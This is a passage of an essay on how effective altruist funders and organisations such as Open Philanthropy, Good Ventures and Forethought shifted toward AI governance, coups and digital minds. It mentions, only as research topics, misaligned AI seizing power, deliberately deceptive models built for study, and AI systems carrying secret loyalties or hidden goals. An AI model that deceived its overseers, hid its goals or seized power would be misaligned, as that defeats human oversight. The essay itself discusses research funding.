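This larger commitment to preventing catastrophe did not extend to most of the wider agenda. In 2023 Open Philanthropy renamed its "Longtermism" portfolio "Global Catastrophic Risks", because it thought that AI and pandemics might also threaten people alive today. The portfolio had programmes for AI, biosecurity, and recruiting and training people. None focused mainly on digital minds, lock-in or space, though some AI governance grants may have supported related work.

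Alignment and other technical safety research received much more. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) reports that Open Philanthropy committed roughly $50 million to technical AI safety in 2024. Berger thought even this spending was too slow, and blamed the difficulty of hiring senior people and disappointment with the results of earlier grants, which had kept Open Philanthropy from noticing soon enough that better AI models were making such research more productive. Early in 2025, Open Philanthropy invited proposals for at least another $40 million of technical work.

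Mainstream AI governance also had steady support. Open Philanthropy (2024) gave $2.5 million to GovAI, which studies AI governance and trains people to work on it. That year, Open Philanthropy's governance team held its first open call for proposals, covering six subjects.

Misuse was the only part of the wider agenda that Open Philanthropy funded on a large scale. Its technical team spent roughly $25 million on benchmarks that test what AI agents can do. Berger reported that the American and British governments, OpenAI and Anthropic were using some of them to find out whether AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or cause pandemics. Open Philanthropy already had staff who understood those dangers, which probably made the grants easier to approve. It also started a forecasting programme in 2024, the closest it had to a programme on epistemics.

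Other leaders of the movement had similar priorities. In August 2023, before the Meta Coordination Forum that had asked Finnveden for his memo, 38 invitees said how effective altruists should divide their resources over the next five years. On average, they gave 47% to reducing existential risk from AI, 12% to pandemics, and 9% to improving the long-term future in ways other than reducing existential risk. These categories do not separate alignment from the newer topics, since respondents could count an AI-enabled dictatorship as an existential risk from AI. The respondents also answered in a hurry. Still, a small group wanted more attention for the newer topics. Asked which neglected cause might deserve more than a fifth of the movement's resources, three people suggested digital sentience and two suggested governance after the arrival of AGI.

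The forum's organisers also asked people how much their organisations deferred to Open Philanthropy when setting priorities. On a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (totally), the average of 23 answers was 4.4. A topic that Open Philanthropy left out could therefore lose support at other organisations too.

### A donor declines to fund digital minds

Open Philanthropy recommends grants, but its funders decide whether to pay for them. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding some smaller areas, which made up less than 5% of its annual grants, and by default would not enter new causes in the near term. It did not plan to fund work on the moral status of digital minds, which Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore.

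Good Ventures said it made the decision because each new cause takes up its leaders' time and energy, and working on so many had "stretched us too thin". It said it did not mean this as a judgement on the value of the work it was leaving. It admitted that it was probably giving up significant opportunities and hoped other donors would take them.

Some donors now fund fellowships for research on digital sentience and support people who want to start organisations in the field. By October 2025 Good Ventures had also changed its mind and was willing to consider grants on digital minds. But the field had gone more than a year without support from longtermism's largest funder, starting just after Finnveden and others had explained why it should grow.

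### New organisations and familiar people

The clearest sign of change is Forethought, an organisation that works mainly on the wider agenda. It began in mid-2024 and took over the legal structure of an older foundation with a similar name. Its website hosts project lists that Finnveden wrote before the present organisation existed. Its founders include MacAskill and Davidson, who had worked at Open Philanthropy alongside Finnveden. Another founder, Max Dalton, had helped announce the Meta Coordination Forum.

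When Forethought introduced itself on the Effective Altruism Forum, it said many problems outside alignment were particularly neglected. It planned to stay small and to write mostly for specialists in think tanks, companies and governments. Two unnamed rich donors had given it enough money to last until about March 2026.

Forethought's later plans closely follow the lists of 2022 to 2024. Its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) proposed more work on preventing AI-enabled coups, on the character that AI systems should have, and on deals that might give misaligned AI a reason not to seize power. Forethought also planned to explore space governance with Toby Ord. The basic budget for 2026 was $4.1 million, enough for about 13 full-time staff, and a larger budget would pay for 16. Open Philanthropy, by then called Coefficient Giving, was recommending Forethought to other donors. Forethought was still advertising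 for researchers on its *Careers* page in August 2026.

Thirteen people is a lot for this subject, since Karnofsky estimated in 2022 that all such organisations together had fewer than 20 people. Technical safety was much larger, with a single training programme, MATS, preparing more than 100 aspiring researchers a year by 2024.

The organisations devoted to digital minds are smaller still. The philosopher Robert Long founded Eleos AI, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems have wellbeing or moral status. Long and colleagues' 2024 report on AI welfare lists Eleos AI as an affiliation for three of its ten authors. The organisation still had three people when Luisa Rodriguez interviewed Long for 80,000 Hours in November 2025. According to 80,000 Hours, she disclosed a conflict of interest on the programme, which is a reminder of how few people work in this field.

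Some of the early money for AI welfare came from an AI company. Transformer's *It's time to take AI welfare seriously* reports that Anthropic helped fund research that led to a report on the subject. Anthropic later hired one of the report's authors. Transformer describes the report as independent, but a field that can't get money from foundations may come to depend on the companies whose conduct it is supposed to assess. That is a good reason for foundations to fund it.

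Karnofsky left the leadership of Open Philanthropy in 2023 to work on AI safety full-time, and by July 2025 he was at Anthropic. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he named 39 projects he wanted people to take on. Most of the examples 80,000 Hours gives are about safety, such as training deceptive models to study them, but they also include keeping secret loyalties out of AI systems and deciding how companies should treat their models. Topics he had struggled to turn into useful work in early 2023 had become ordinary tasks for a company's staff. However, he described persuasion, which had been on his old lists, as an overrated risk.

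In a 2025 essay, MacAskill argued that effective altruism should take on the entire transition to a society with AGI, of which alignment is only one part. He had a stake in this argument, as a founder of an organisation that works on the other parts. He still had to make the case, which suggests that the movement had not yet changed as much as its reading lists had.

Career advice has changed somewhat. Forethought says on its *Donate* page that its research helped to shape 80,000 Hours' list of the world's top problems, though it has an incentive to overstate its influence when seeking donations. 80,000 Hours advises many people who are choosing a first job in the field, so a change to its list could affect where they apply.

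### Why it happened

A few pieces of evidence suggest that the lists themselves may have helped change priorities. In its first weeks, the FTX Future Fund offered $5,000 for each new project idea that it liked enough to publish. One entrant proposed research on how longtermist donors should invest, and credited the idea to Karnofsky's recent post. Forethought also named the Open Philanthropy team where Finnveden and Davidson had worked as one of its models.

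But some priorities were set too early for the lists to have influenced them. The Future Fund launched with epistemics, values and space among its interests only four days after Karnofsky's post, so it must have chosen them for other reasons. Bostrom, Dafoe, Aird and others had been discussing such topics for years. MacAskill helped run the fund and later co-founded Forethought, and Davidson moved there from research at Open Philanthropy. A small group of friends and colleagues wrote the lists, advised the donors and founded the organisations. The lists probably helped them explain their plans to one another and recruit newcomers, but the plans might well have existed without the lists.

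ChatGPT is another possible cause of the change. OpenAI released it in November 2022, too late to have influenced Karnofsky's eleven questions or Clarke and Whittlestone's survey, but it could have influenced everything after that. Berger wrote that continued rapid advances had led him to expect more transformative outcomes from AI. Forethought's founders thought AI might do most of the research on AI within two to eight years. Someone who expects that would think there is little time to prepare for its effects on government or on digital minds, and may prefer to start an organisation now.

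However, the same expectation could lead people to concentrate on alignment. If dangerous systems are only a few years away and nobody can yet make them safe, everyone who can help might drop other projects to do so. Berger responded to faster progress mainly by wanting more technical research. Shorter timelines therefore explain why people felt a need to hurry, but not why some of them chose to work on the risk of coups or on digital minds.

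The growth of the alignment field offers a partial explanation. Very few people worked on alignment in 2014. By 2023 the field had training programmes, company teams and a large foundation behind it, so an extra year of work on something else could seem more valuable. Berger estimated that the supply of good enough grants for reducing catastrophic risks had been growing by around 50% a year, a rate that would more than double it in two years.

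Alignment could still use more money and people after it had grown. Open Philanthropy concluded in 2025 that it had been giving too little to technical safety, and Karnofsky thought there was more useful work available than people realised. A large field can deserve more money even if a neighbouring field with a dozen people has a stronger claim to it. Alignment researchers were not leaving for lack of work, and the available evidence suggests that the work was becoming easier to do well.

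AI policy was growing too. In 2023 Britain held an international summit on AI safety and President Biden issued an executive order on AI. Britain, the United States and Japan set up government AI safety institutes. This gave researchers more officials to talk to about surveillance or military AI. But much of the attention went to the risks that Open Philanthropy was already funding people to study, and it faded quickly. According to Berger, governments were less interested in AI safety in 2024 than in 2023. The governor of California vetoed a safety bill, and companies and others organised against regulation. Forethought began during this decline and planned to study ideas outside ordinary political debate, so a boom in policy jobs can't have been its main motive.

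The best explanation probably combines several of these causes. A group of researchers already believed that alignment would not be enough, and faster progress made them think the other problems were close. Because the safety field had grown, they could work on those problems without feeling they had abandoned alignment. Then two donors gave some of them an office and salaries. This account depends heavily on a few people, which is consistent with the small size of the result.

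### Did the wider agenda spread people too thin?

Some people thought the movement was trying to do too much. Good Ventures said this about its own work, and a similar complaint applies to longtermists generally. Few experienced researchers can think clearly about a future unlike anything in the past. If one of them spends a year on the rights of copied minds, there may be nobody to take their place in alignment research. Open Philanthropy's trouble with hiring shows that money can't easily replace such people.

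Defenders of the wider agenda can argue that it costs little. Suppose, for illustration, that donors moved $4 million from a $50 million budget for technical safety to a neglected field that already had $4 million. The neglected field's funding would double, while technical safety's would shrink by 8%. If returns are logarithmic, as Open Philanthropy usually assumes, that cut would lose about an eighth of what doubling the technical safety budget would gain. The move would therefore do harm only if doubling technical safety's funding was worth more than about eight times as much as doubling the neglected field's.

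This is a strong argument for small grants if the neglected field has good people who can use the money. It is weaker for a foundation whose leaders have to learn about each field before approving a grant. Twenty small grants in twenty unfamiliar fields might take more of their time than one large grant to researchers they have known for years. But critics of Good Ventures doubted that digital minds needed more attention than other work it was happy to fund. They suspected that "limited capacity" was a polite way of saying the donors were unconvinced. Limited capacity and lack of conviction may be hard to tell apart, since it takes more effort to defend a grant that one only half believes in.

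Regranting deals with much of the problem, because a donor can set a budget and let someone better informed choose the projects. The Future Fund approved most regrants within 72 hours and used less than half as much staff time per dollar on them as on its open call. It also judged that it would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the regrants, by value, anyway. But it reached these conclusions within months, before most of the projects had produced anything and when more than half of the regrantors had not yet used their budgets.

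The shortage of experienced people is harder to overcome. A philosopher of mind or a constitutional lawyer might contribute little to technical safety, so hiring them to work on AI welfare or coups takes almost nothing away from alignment. But someone like Davidson could study either takeoff speeds or coups, so whichever subject they leave loses much more.

Some projects don't require donors to choose between misalignment and other AI risks. Forethought, for example, wanted to support technical research on detecting secret loyalties in AI systems. A method that detects whether an AI is secretly working for a company's chief executive might also detect whether it is secretly pursuing its own goals, so a donor who cares only about alignment would have good reason to fund it.
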